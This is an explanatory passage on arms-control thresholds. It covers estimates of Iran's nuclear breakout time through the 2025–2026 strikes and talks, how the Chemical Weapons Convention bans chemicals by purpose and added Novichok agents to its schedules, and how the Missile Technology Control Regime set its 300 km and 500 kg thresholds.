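| 5,060 | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% or less | Just over 1 year | Arms Control Association |

The estimates for 6,500 and 6,000 machines differ by about four months, although both assume the same stock. Different assumptions about each machine's output can account for much of the gap. IR-1s had been averaging between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and Heinonen used the top of that range. Using the bottom would lengthen his estimates by a third. He noted that his results fell short of the US goal of one year and that it was important to know what values the US had used. The US government reportedly ran its own IR-1s to test its assumptions, which gave it better evidence than most analysts had. Other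 estimates vary because analysts disagree about how quickly Iran could rearrange its machines, how many would break, and how much material it would waste.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) points out that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did not itself require a one-year breakout time. The deal's thresholds apply to things inspectors can count or weigh, such as centrifuges and gas. Nobody had to settle the disputes over assumptions to say whether Iran was complying, because those disputes affected only estimates of how long breakout would take under the limits. This was sensible, but it also meant that Iran's breakout time could change while Iran kept every limit.

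President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, gaining experience with more advanced centrifuges. An agreement can remove centrifuges and uranium from a country, but it cannot remove that experience. State Department officials later judged that a return to the same limits would leave Iran with a breakout time of less than a year, because it now knew how to use better machines.

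### Why a year

Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said the Obama administration aimed to keep Iran from breaking out faster than other countries could intervene. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under Obama, said the year was meant to leave time for an international response. Both accounts appear in the Congressional Research Service report.

Heinonen divided that time between detecting a violation and acting on it. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, he thought the IAEA would see it within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to act. A concealed violation would take much longer to uncover. Inspectors would depend on environmental samples (dust wiped from surfaces and analysed for traces of enriched uranium), and the first results would take at least two months. A second round of sampling and Iran's explanations would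 add a month or more. He calculated that this would leave governments only three or four months to act. Iran could also drag out a dispute over what counted as a breach.

Two breakout estimates of the same length can therefore give very different amounts of warning. Eric Brewer, a former official of the US National Intelligence Council, argued in 2021 that Iran would be unlikely to attempt a breakout even if it needed less than a year, because the deal's monitoring would almost certainly expose the attempt. By his reasoning, a breakout time of a few months with inspectors in the plants is safer than a year without them.

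### From one year to one week

As Iran exceeded the limits, the estimates fell. By June 2020 they ranged from three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran would need as little as one week. A year later General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress it would need 10 to 15 days.

By then breakout time had nearly stopped being useful. Once a state can produce enough material for its first bomb in a week, a larger stock can hardly shorten that time, but it can supply material for more bombs. So public discussion shifted to how many bombs the material could make.

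The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). At 60%, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 kg gives 10.6 SQs, though further enrichment would lose a little of the uranium-235 in the waste. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters explainer in The Straits Times, bases its count of ten weapons "according to an IAEA yardstick" on this calculation. Iran had uranium that would yield about ten SQs if it finished enriching all of it, but it did not have ten weapons or the metal for one. Any doubt about whether 25 kg is the right figure for a bomb also applies to the count.

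### The weapon, the secret plant and the decision

Breakout time ends when the state has enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, still in the form of gas. To get a weapon, it must then convert the gas to metal, make the core, assemble it with the other components and fit the result to a missile. When negotiators concluded the deal with Iran, US intelligence estimated that the steps other than producing the material would take one year. It assumed that Iran could do this work while it enriched uranium, so the total time to a weapon was also about a year.

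If a state makes the material and builds the weapon at the same time, the slower job determines when it has a bomb. In 2015 each would have taken Iran about a year. By 2022 the estimate for the material had fallen to a week, but a State Department official still put the weapon work at about a year. Breakout time had shrunk about fiftyfold, while the estimated time to a bomb had barely changed. Milley put the weapon work at "several months" in 2023, though the Congressional Research Service called his assumptions unclear, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at about two years. Weapon work is also easier to hide than enrichment, which helps explain why governments preferred to quote breakout time, which they could measure.

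The estimates also assume that a state would use its declared plants. US officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, an approach analysts call *sneak-out*. Corey Hinderstein, a former US official who worked on carrying out the deal, wrote that sneak-out would take longer than breakout. By March 2024, neither the US government nor the IAEA had publicly described evidence of a secret plant, but past failures to detect secret work are a reason for caution. Heinonen lists the Soviet centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years, the programmes of Iraq, Libya and South Africa, a Syrian reactor and a North Korean centrifuge plant.

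He also described *creep-out*, in which a state slowly builds up its stock while appearing to comply. Under the interim agreement, Iran's stock of 3.5% gas should have stayed below 7.5 tonnes, but no IAEA report in the following period showed it below that level.

Breakout time measures what a state can do, which is weak evidence of what its leaders want. After 2007 US intelligence repeatedly judged that Iran could build a bomb but had not decided to. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits, which gave other countries a chance to influence them. Between 2019 and 2020 Iran's breakout time fell by half or more, and its officials told the IAEA of each step in advance. The Arms Control Association took this as a sign that Tehran was bargaining for sanctions relief, and the advance notice fits that explanation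 better than a dash for a bomb.

A state would also have little reason to break out for a single bomb. Testing it would reveal the state's intentions and use up its only weapon, while skipping the test would mean relying on an untried design. Producing enough material for several bombs would take longer, giving others more time to notice and intervene.

### Critics with opposite fears

The Arms Control Association and FPRI agree on many of these faults, including the artificial goal of one bomb, but disagree about whom the number misleads.

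The association, which supported the deal, feared that people would mistake a short breakout time for the time left before Iran had a weapon. In 2020 it warned that people could use the estimate to justify a military strike to stop Iran before it had one SQ. It argued that a strike would only delay the programme and might convince Tehran that it needed a bomb to deter further strikes. It wanted limits on enrichment alongside diplomacy on regional security and economic incentives.

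In an early 2015 essay, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) warned that a long breakout time would make a weak deal look strong. It distinguished *nominal* breakout time, the usual figure, from *effective* breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to be reasonably sure of having a usable weapon. Effective breakout time depends on how sure Iran wants to be. North Korea's first tests, which used plutonium, showed that even two bombs' worth of material might not be enough. FPRI also doubted that disconnecting surplus centrifuges would hold Iran back for a year. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not identify any way to disable them that would take more than six months to reverse. FPRI expected Iran to use Fordow, a small plant deep underground, where slow enrichment would matter less because airstrikes might not reach it.

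Iran had to keep shipping out or converting the uranium it made to stay below the limit on stock. FPRI argued that Iran could stop doing so and blame a technical fault, whereas to break a limit on machines alone, it would have to install new ones in view of inspectors. This difference is real, but when Iran exceeded the stock limit in 2019, it did so openly, after the United States had left the deal.

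Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms-control policy in Obama's White House, told FPRI's readers that the administration needed the one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service much the same, but also called breakout time a useful way to quantify negotiating goals and organise talks about enrichment.

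That second use is the best argument for the measure. Breakout time gave negotiators a common unit for trading centrifuges against kilograms of gas, so they could judge whether 1,000 fewer machines were worth 200 kg more gas. It also related the limits to how long governments would have to respond, which mattered to them. FPRI questioned whether more time would help, since a government that had begun a dash for a bomb was unlikely to be talked out of it, and suggested that the prospect of an immediate attack might deter better. That argument has some force, but it relies on the threat being credible every time and on the attackers knowing what to hit.

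### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. *Israel-Iran 2025* (2025), a House of Commons Library briefing for British members of parliament, put Iran's breakout time at close to zero. Israel called its attack "pre-emptive" and said Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to the Library's summary as reposted by Tax Research UK.

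The IAEA's findings supported both sides. On 31 May it reported "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy*. In the same report, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run such a programme until the early 2000s and had failed to declare material and activities at three sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board on 9 June that the agency could not ignore more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium or give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

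Finding "no credible indications" of a weapons programme does not prove that none existed, and inspectors had lost much of their access in 2021. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna nevertheless treated the absence of evidence as confirmation that it had no such programme, in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*. Neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Israel's phrase "closer than ever" was true of Iran's uranium, but it did not show that Iran's leaders had made that decision.

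Breakout time alone cannot explain the date of the attack. By the American estimate, Iran had been about a week from one significant quantity (SQ) since March 2022, yet no country bombed it for more than three years. Iran's stock had grown over that period, and the board's finding had come the day before the attack. The short breakout time made it easier to call the attack urgent, much as the association had feared five years earlier.

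The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and cut off the information that any estimate of breakout time depends on. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

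Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes. Afterwards the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, its enrichment level or its location. It had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021, when its access to the workshops that made them ended. Of the inputs to a breakout estimate, only the target of one SQ was still known. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a little over 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remained in tunnels at Isfahan, but no inspector had checked.

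The experience also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. It accused the United States and Israel of using inspectors' findings as legal cover for attacks, and military action had followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, as the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* noted in November 2026. A state that expects its declarations to help justify an air strike will be slower to make them.

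### The 2026 war and the talks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva. They said they wanted to change Iran's regime and hit its nuclear and ballistic missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April.

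On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. American officials had earlier read journalists a draft that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and Washington to waive sanctions without ending them permanently (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). Dilution undoes enrichment work, so it lengthens breakout time even if all the uranium-235 stays in the country.

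The memorandum also committed Iran to maintaining the "status quo" of its programme, but nobody outside Iran knew all the facts needed to define it. Darya Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, pointed out that the text did not mention systematic IAEA inspections, and called for a thorough survey of the programme first. Within a week Washington and Tehran were arguing over whether monitors could verify Iran's compliance at all. Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks Will Be A 'Heavy Slog'* reported that former officials who had worked on earlier talks expected verification to be slow and difficult.

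The memorandum gave negotiators 60 days, until 17 August, to reach a final agreement. They failed, and fighting resumed. Much of the dispute was about the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for about a fifth of the world's oil, which Iran had closed to most traffic. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

On 6 October Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity, but he gave no number. The Reuters explainer in The Straits Times suggested that the reduction could apply to purity, output or the number of sites. The baseline was also unclear, because not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium at the time. The bombing had already greatly reduced capacity from its early 2025 level, and measuring a further reduction would require a figure for present capacity.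 The 2015 negotiators disagreed about how many months of breakout time 5,060 centrifuges implied, but they knew how many centrifuges Iran had.

Iran's conditions were easier to check in principle. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, replied that Iran would neither give up enrichment nor hand over its uranium, though Iranian authorities had said they could agree to dilute the most highly enriched part (The Korea Times' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium*). JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* reports that in November Araghchi spoke of "clear red lines" and said the stockpile would not leave the country. He meant concessions that Iran would refuse, not a line that triggers a response. He added that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now". The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council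 repeated the refusal to send uranium abroad.

The two positions leave some room for agreement on dilution. But a deal that left the uranium in Iran would depend more on inspection than one that removed it, because Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again if it had enough centrifuges.

The IAEA's next report, on 13 November, said the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 strikes and that no inspector had ever seen (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In June, the agency did not even know the plant's exact location. Grossi proposed a gradual return of inspectors, and Iran ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France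 and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Qatar said on 1 December that it was still trying to revive the talks. A few days later an American official said no negotiations were under way, and Trump had put off deciding his next steps until the new year, according to an Axios report relayed in Arabic by Lebanon24 (*Despite the mediators' efforts, no serious talks with Iran*). Araghchi said on 5 December the June memorandum remained an "available basis" for negotiation (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

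## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban by purpose, with lists for inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals by purpose, so it sets no quantity at which a chemical becomes a weapon. The treaty contains many numbers, but most of them determine which factories must report their production and admit inspectors. If one of those numbers is wrong, a plant may escape inspection, but a weapon made there is still illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans by purpose, but it has no thresholds.

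### The general purpose criterion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty for its 193 members. Article II defines a *toxic chemical* as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Under the general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and their *precursors*, the ingredients that react to form them, are weapons unless their types and quantities fit a permitted purpose.

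The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose. The broadest is peaceful work in industry, farming, research and medicine. States may also use them to develop protection against chemical weapons, and for military purposes that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as fuelling a rocket. The fourth is law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War, is now used in bulk to make plastics. Suppose a company makes 40,000 tonnes of it a year and pipes it all to a neighbouring plant that makes mattress foam. Phosgene is toxic, but the Convention does not count this phosgene as a weapon, because its purpose is industrial and the quantity matches the output of foam. If the army fills a shell with two kilograms from the same pipe, those two kilograms are a weapon, even though they are chemically identical to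 the rest. The shell is also a weapon, even while it is empty, if its makers designed it specifically to spread poison.

The test of types and quantities matters most when nobody admits to a forbidden purpose. Suppose the company instead keeps 500 tonnes of phosgene in cylinders and says it is for making foam, but has no plant that could use it. Although an inspector cannot observe the company's intention, comparing the stock with what its plants could use gives evidence of purpose. The amount that looks suspicious depends on the business.

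A ban by purpose covers a new poison from the day someone invents it, which no list can do. But governments that distrust each other will judge doubtful cases differently.

### What the three schedules do

The treaty includes three schedules of chemicals so that inspectors do not have to start by judging purpose at every chemical plant in the world. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* says these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Its criteria for each schedule weigh a chemical's danger against its ordinary uses.

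Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A chemical is a candidate if some state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It can also qualify if it closely resembles a listed agent, is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or is an ingredient in the final step of making a listed agent. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas and ricin.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a "significant risk" as weapons or precursors but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as BZ, an incapacitating drug. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been or could be used as weapons and that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

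None of these criteria is numerical, not even the one for toxicity. States only have to take them "into account" when they consider adding a chemical, which leaves room for argument.

Numerical thresholds then determine whether a plant must make a declaration. The table combines the treaty's declaration rules, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), with the levels at which the OPCW may routinely inspect plants. For Schedule 2, the inspection levels are ten times the declaration levels, according to UK government guidance (2025).

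| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year in a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory; any amount for protective work | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at one plant |
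| All unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes at one site | 200 tonnes at one site |

Declaration thresholds are higher for chemicals with more ordinary trade. A kilogram of BZ is unusual, but a one-kilogram threshold for phosgene would swamp the OPCW with reports about plastics production. A company that makes 40,000 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare its plant and may be inspected. Two kilograms of phosgene in an army's shell are far below the declaration threshold, but the ban applies to them in full.

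Schedule 1 is the only schedule that also carries a hard limit. Under the OPCW's consolidated text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may acquire no more than one tonne a year. Apart from small laboratories and a few sites limited to 10 kg a year, it must make them in a single facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500. Limits on vessel size are useful because an inspector can measure a tank on any visit, without relying on records of what went through it.

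The last two rows of the table cover chemicals that appear on no schedule. A plant that makes them in bulk can often switch products, and UK government guidance for inspected firms (2016) gives this as the reason for including them. The special rule for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine exists because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

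Inspections of these sites are light. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has software pick sites at random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each one. An inspection lasts up to 24 hours and follows five days' notice. Schedule 3 and unlisted sites share a yearly limit of three inspections plus 5% of the state's declared sites of both kinds, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would have at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 would have at most 20, so on average inspectors would visit each site no more than once every fifty years.

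On these visits, inspectors look in particular for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples to check for any undeclared scheduled chemical. A nerve agent missing from the lists would be illegal, but the routine tests were not designed to detect it.

### Why the lists did not change for 23 years

One such group is known loosely as *Novichok*, Russian for "newcomer". It comprises several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War under a secret programme called Foliant. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, published their chemical structures in a memoir at the end of the 2000s. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

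Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations. According to *Updating the CWC* (2020), by the chemist Stefano Costanzi and the biodefence researcher Gregory Koblentz, governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping others to make a new class of nerve agent by publicising it. The treaty's schedules are public, so listing the agents would have revealed their existence.

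Later the obstacle was a lack of verifiable evidence. According to Alexander Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, its Scientific Advisory Board looked at Novichoks in 2011, but published descriptions of the agents contradicted each other and nobody could verify them. His paper *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* recounts that the subject reached the OPCW's agenda only after somebody used one of the agents. The general purpose criterion may also have reduced the urgency, since the ban already covered Novichoks without any listing.

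The procedure itself was not the obstacle. For technical changes to the annexes, Article XV of the convention provides a shortcut around ordinary treaty amendment:

1. A member state proposes the change, and the OPCW's director-general evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends that the parties accept or reject it.
3. The recommendation stands if no state objects within 90 days. If one does, the yearly Conference of the States Parties decides.
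4. An approved change normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the director-general announces it.

No parliament has to ratify a change, and a state that dislikes one cannot stay outside it, as it could with an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties had used this shortcut twice before the Novichok decision. In 1999 they dropped the 30 days' notice for transfers of five milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, for medical and diagnostic purposes, because the rule was delaying shipments far too small for a weapon. In 2005 they set deadlines for states that joined late to convert old weapons plants. The Novichok decision was the first change to the schedules, though Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first ever modification to the treaty.

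### Salisbury and the rival proposals

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same chemical. Sturgess sprayed some on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain accused Russia of the attack, which Russia denied. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though the OPCW's report did not use the word "Novichok".

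In April Guatemala asked whether the incident should lead to a change in the schedules. Russia also suggested that the OPCW's staff draft a change, but only a member state can formally propose one. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two large families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia proposed five groups of its own on 30 November.

The two sides disagreed about how widely to draw the list. Kelle reports an estimate that the joint proposal's families contained about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, not counting some further variations. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the wider families would include substances of fairly low toxicity. Academic critics worried that both proposals left out some types of agent.

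A wide family is much harder to evade, because a chemist cannot escape it by making a small change to a listed molecule. For Novichoks, it also does little harm to industry. The Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for them, so a factory is unlikely to hold one for a legitimate purpose. A wide family of Schedule 3 chemicals would harm industry far more.

Russia's other three groups went beyond the joint proposal. One was a single additional Novichok agent. Another contained two families of carbamates, nerve poisons unrelated to Novichoks, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The last had 14 chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The director-general evaluated them and found that they did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

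On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council endorsed the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Six weeks later the council voted down the Russian package. Most of its contents were acceptable, but Russia had submitted the five groups together, and members could not agree on the 14 disputed chemicals. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the November conference.

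Russia then offered to merge the proposals. The three sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. At the time the same governments were accusing Russia of shielding Syria over its chemical attacks and of carrying out the attack in Salisbury. The published criteria helped them agree, because the dispute over the 14 chemicals was about whether they fitted Schedule 1, and the parties could settle that without deciding who had poisoned the Skripals.

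The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). This was about twenty months after the first formal proposal.

It also exposed a gap in the treaty, which has no explicit rules for declaring chemicals that join a schedule later. The OPCW's staff filled it in *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) by applying the existing rules for Schedule 1. A state already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility, and planning to continue in 2021, had until 2 October 2020 to declare that facility. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that states that had already dismantled such a facility did not have to declare it. Their example is the Russian research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet weapons scientists say the Novichok work began. In April 2018, a month after Britain's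 accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre. The published reason was that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile.

The new entries have had some effect on declarations. The 2024 edition of an OPCW reference work lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and 2023, including 84 newly added to Schedule 1, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

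### The agent that the new list missed

In April 2020, before the changes took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned of a gap in them. Two of the new entries covered whole families of Novichoks, but the entry for the additional agent from Russia's package covered only that agent. They recommended adding its whole family, along with a related family that Mirzayanov had described, so that nobody could use a variant to avoid the schedule.

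That August, a little over two months after the updated list took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW analysed his samples at Germany's request and reported a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Its structure combined features of the newly listed agents, and it appears to have belonged to the kind of family that Costanzi and Koblentz wanted to add.

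The poisoning was still a use of a chemical weapon under Article II. The missing entry affected monitoring, because a laboratory making the agent had no Schedule 1 declaration to file. Other states could still pursue the case, and in October 2021 Britain and 44 other parties used the convention's consultation procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them, and accused several European states of misusing the treaty.

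The parties could also have requested a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a site that one state suspects. No state had ever requested one. Kelle doubted that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who poisoned Navalny, and was sure it would have divided the parties further. A rule based on purpose covers every poison, but enforcing it takes a government willing to accuse another and evidence that outsiders accept.

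Kelle concluded from the case that no list will ever be complete, but he still thought the schedules useful for verification because the officials who apply the treaty day to day often prefer a list. The lists can be hard to use, though. A chemist can tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, but a customs officer usually cannot, and no one can print a full list to check against when a family has no fixed number of members. Researchers have proposed software to do the matching, but states would have to agree on how to test it before relying on it.

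His main recommendation was that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their May 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

### Disputes over what counts as a permitted purpose

Some of the hardest arguments under the convention concern chemicals that governments openly own, such as tear gas. The treaty defines a *riot control agent* as an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but under Article I, in the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each party undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". Police may therefore use a tear-gas grenade against rioters, but an army may not use the same grenade against enemy soldiers in a trench.

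The treaty treats the two cases differently because tear gas carries extra dangers on a battlefield. Soldiers who run from it may run into gunfire. Troops under attack also cannot tell at once whether a cloud contains tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate with chemical weapons. But the treaty does not define "method of warfare". American policy since 1975 has allowed a few defensive uses in war, such as controlling rioting prisoners and rescuing downed aircrew, which other states may see as a step toward wider use.

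The war in Ukraine has put this rule under the most pressure. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russian forces of using riot control agents as a method of warfare, and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denied the accusations and has made its own against Ukraine. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine had asked for the analysis, and the OPCW's task did not include deciding who had used the gas. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemical weapons was increasing.

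Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so by definition it cannot be a riot control agent. Farmers may use it to treat soil, but no reading of the law-enforcement exemption covers firing it at soldiers. CS is lawful to own, so the case depends on where and why somebody used it. Finding CS in a trench near the front is strong evidence of its use in war, but does not show who used it.

A second dispute concerns drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as strong opioids and anaesthetics. In October 2002 Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into the building and then stormed it, and the drugs killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could present this as law enforcement, because its forces were ending a siege on its own territory. Article II helps that argument because it permits law enforcement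 "including" riot control, which implies that the police may use some toxic chemicals for other tasks.

Critics feared that a state could use the exemption as cover for a weapons programme. A police force that stocks a drug for knocking out everyone in a crowded room needs the same aerosol research, and much the same equipment, as an army that wants to incapacitate enemy soldiers. A drug released into the air may put one person to sleep and kill another, because nobody can control how much each person inhales.

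In December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties adopted an understanding that using such drugs as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The Novichok decision was made by consensus, but this one went to a vote, and Russia was among the opponents. The decision excluded one way of using a class of drugs from one of the four permitted purposes and left their medical use alone. It added nothing to the schedules and set no dose or quantity.

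## Missile range and payload: the export regime and the INF Treaty

A rocket that carries a satellite into orbit can carry a bomb to another country if its owner changes the payload and the guidance software. Governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear-capable missiles in the 1980s therefore faced much the same problem as the chemical negotiators did with phosgene. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, while the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) bases its export controls on how far a rocket could carry a given load, whatever the buyer wants it for. The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, the year the regime began, used range alone.

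### Where the two numbers came from

Until the 1970s the United States treated missiles much like other arms and helped the rocket programmes of India, Brazil and Pakistan. According to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attitudes changed after South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles between 1978 and 1980 and India launched a satellite. In November 1982 the Reagan administration made it policy to hinder the spread of missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" and opened talks with the other G7 countries. American officials then had to decide which missiles met that description.

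In *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), Richard Speier, who had worked on missile non-proliferation at the Pentagon, gives a first-hand account of what followed. According to the passage that CSIS reprints, a Defense Department working group met on 3 June 1983 and tentatively defined a nuclear-capable missile by payload, range and accuracy.

A staff member of the nuclear non-proliferation group at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload that countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The working group used this estimate to set the payload figure at 500 kg, near the bottom of the range.

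The range threshold was based on Korea, the most compact region to which such missiles might spread. A military planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which takes about 300 km.

The group proposed an accuracy standard under which half the shots should land within 10 km of the target. A less accurate missile carrying a 20-kiloton bomb would do significantly less damage to a spread-out city. The standard would probably have excluded very little, because an error of 10 km is large for a flight of 300 km. The regime's present list defines a complete missile only by range and payload.

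Both surviving numbers are based on an adversary that builds heavy bombs and fights in a small region. Like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, the 500 kg figure is based on a crude design, so a state with lighter warheads could use a missile below the threshold. The estimate also covered only the "medium-term future" as of 1983. It suited the problem well in 1987, because the Soviet-designed Scud was then the only widespread ballistic missile above the threshold.

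From 1979, the United States limited South Korea's own missiles to a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg under a separate bilateral arrangement. The two governments raised the range limit to 300 km in 1997 and to 800 km in 2012, and dropped all the limits in 2021.

### What the members promise

Seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987, and it now has 35 members. It has no secretariat and decides by consensus. Its common rules are a set of guidelines and a list of controlled items, called the annex.

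Category I contains complete rockets and drones that reach both thresholds, along with their major parts, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Under the guidelines, reprinted in the US government's MTCR handbook (2017), members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items "regardless of their purpose". On rare occasions a member may approve an export, but it must first obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated. The guidelines bar exports of factories that make Category I systems, without exception, "until further notice".

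Category II covers engines, materials, instruments and other items with many civilian uses, as well as complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km with a lighter payload. Members decide on these exports case by case. Under a "no undercut" policy, they also agree to refuse a sale that another member has refused, so that their own firms do not profit from the refusal.

Ozga notes in a history of the regime that the first guidelines dealt only with the delivery of nuclear weapons. In January 1993 members extended them to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The 500 kg figure is based on the weight of an early atomic bomb, so it has no comparable basis for biological or nerve agents, which could be dangerous at much lower weights.

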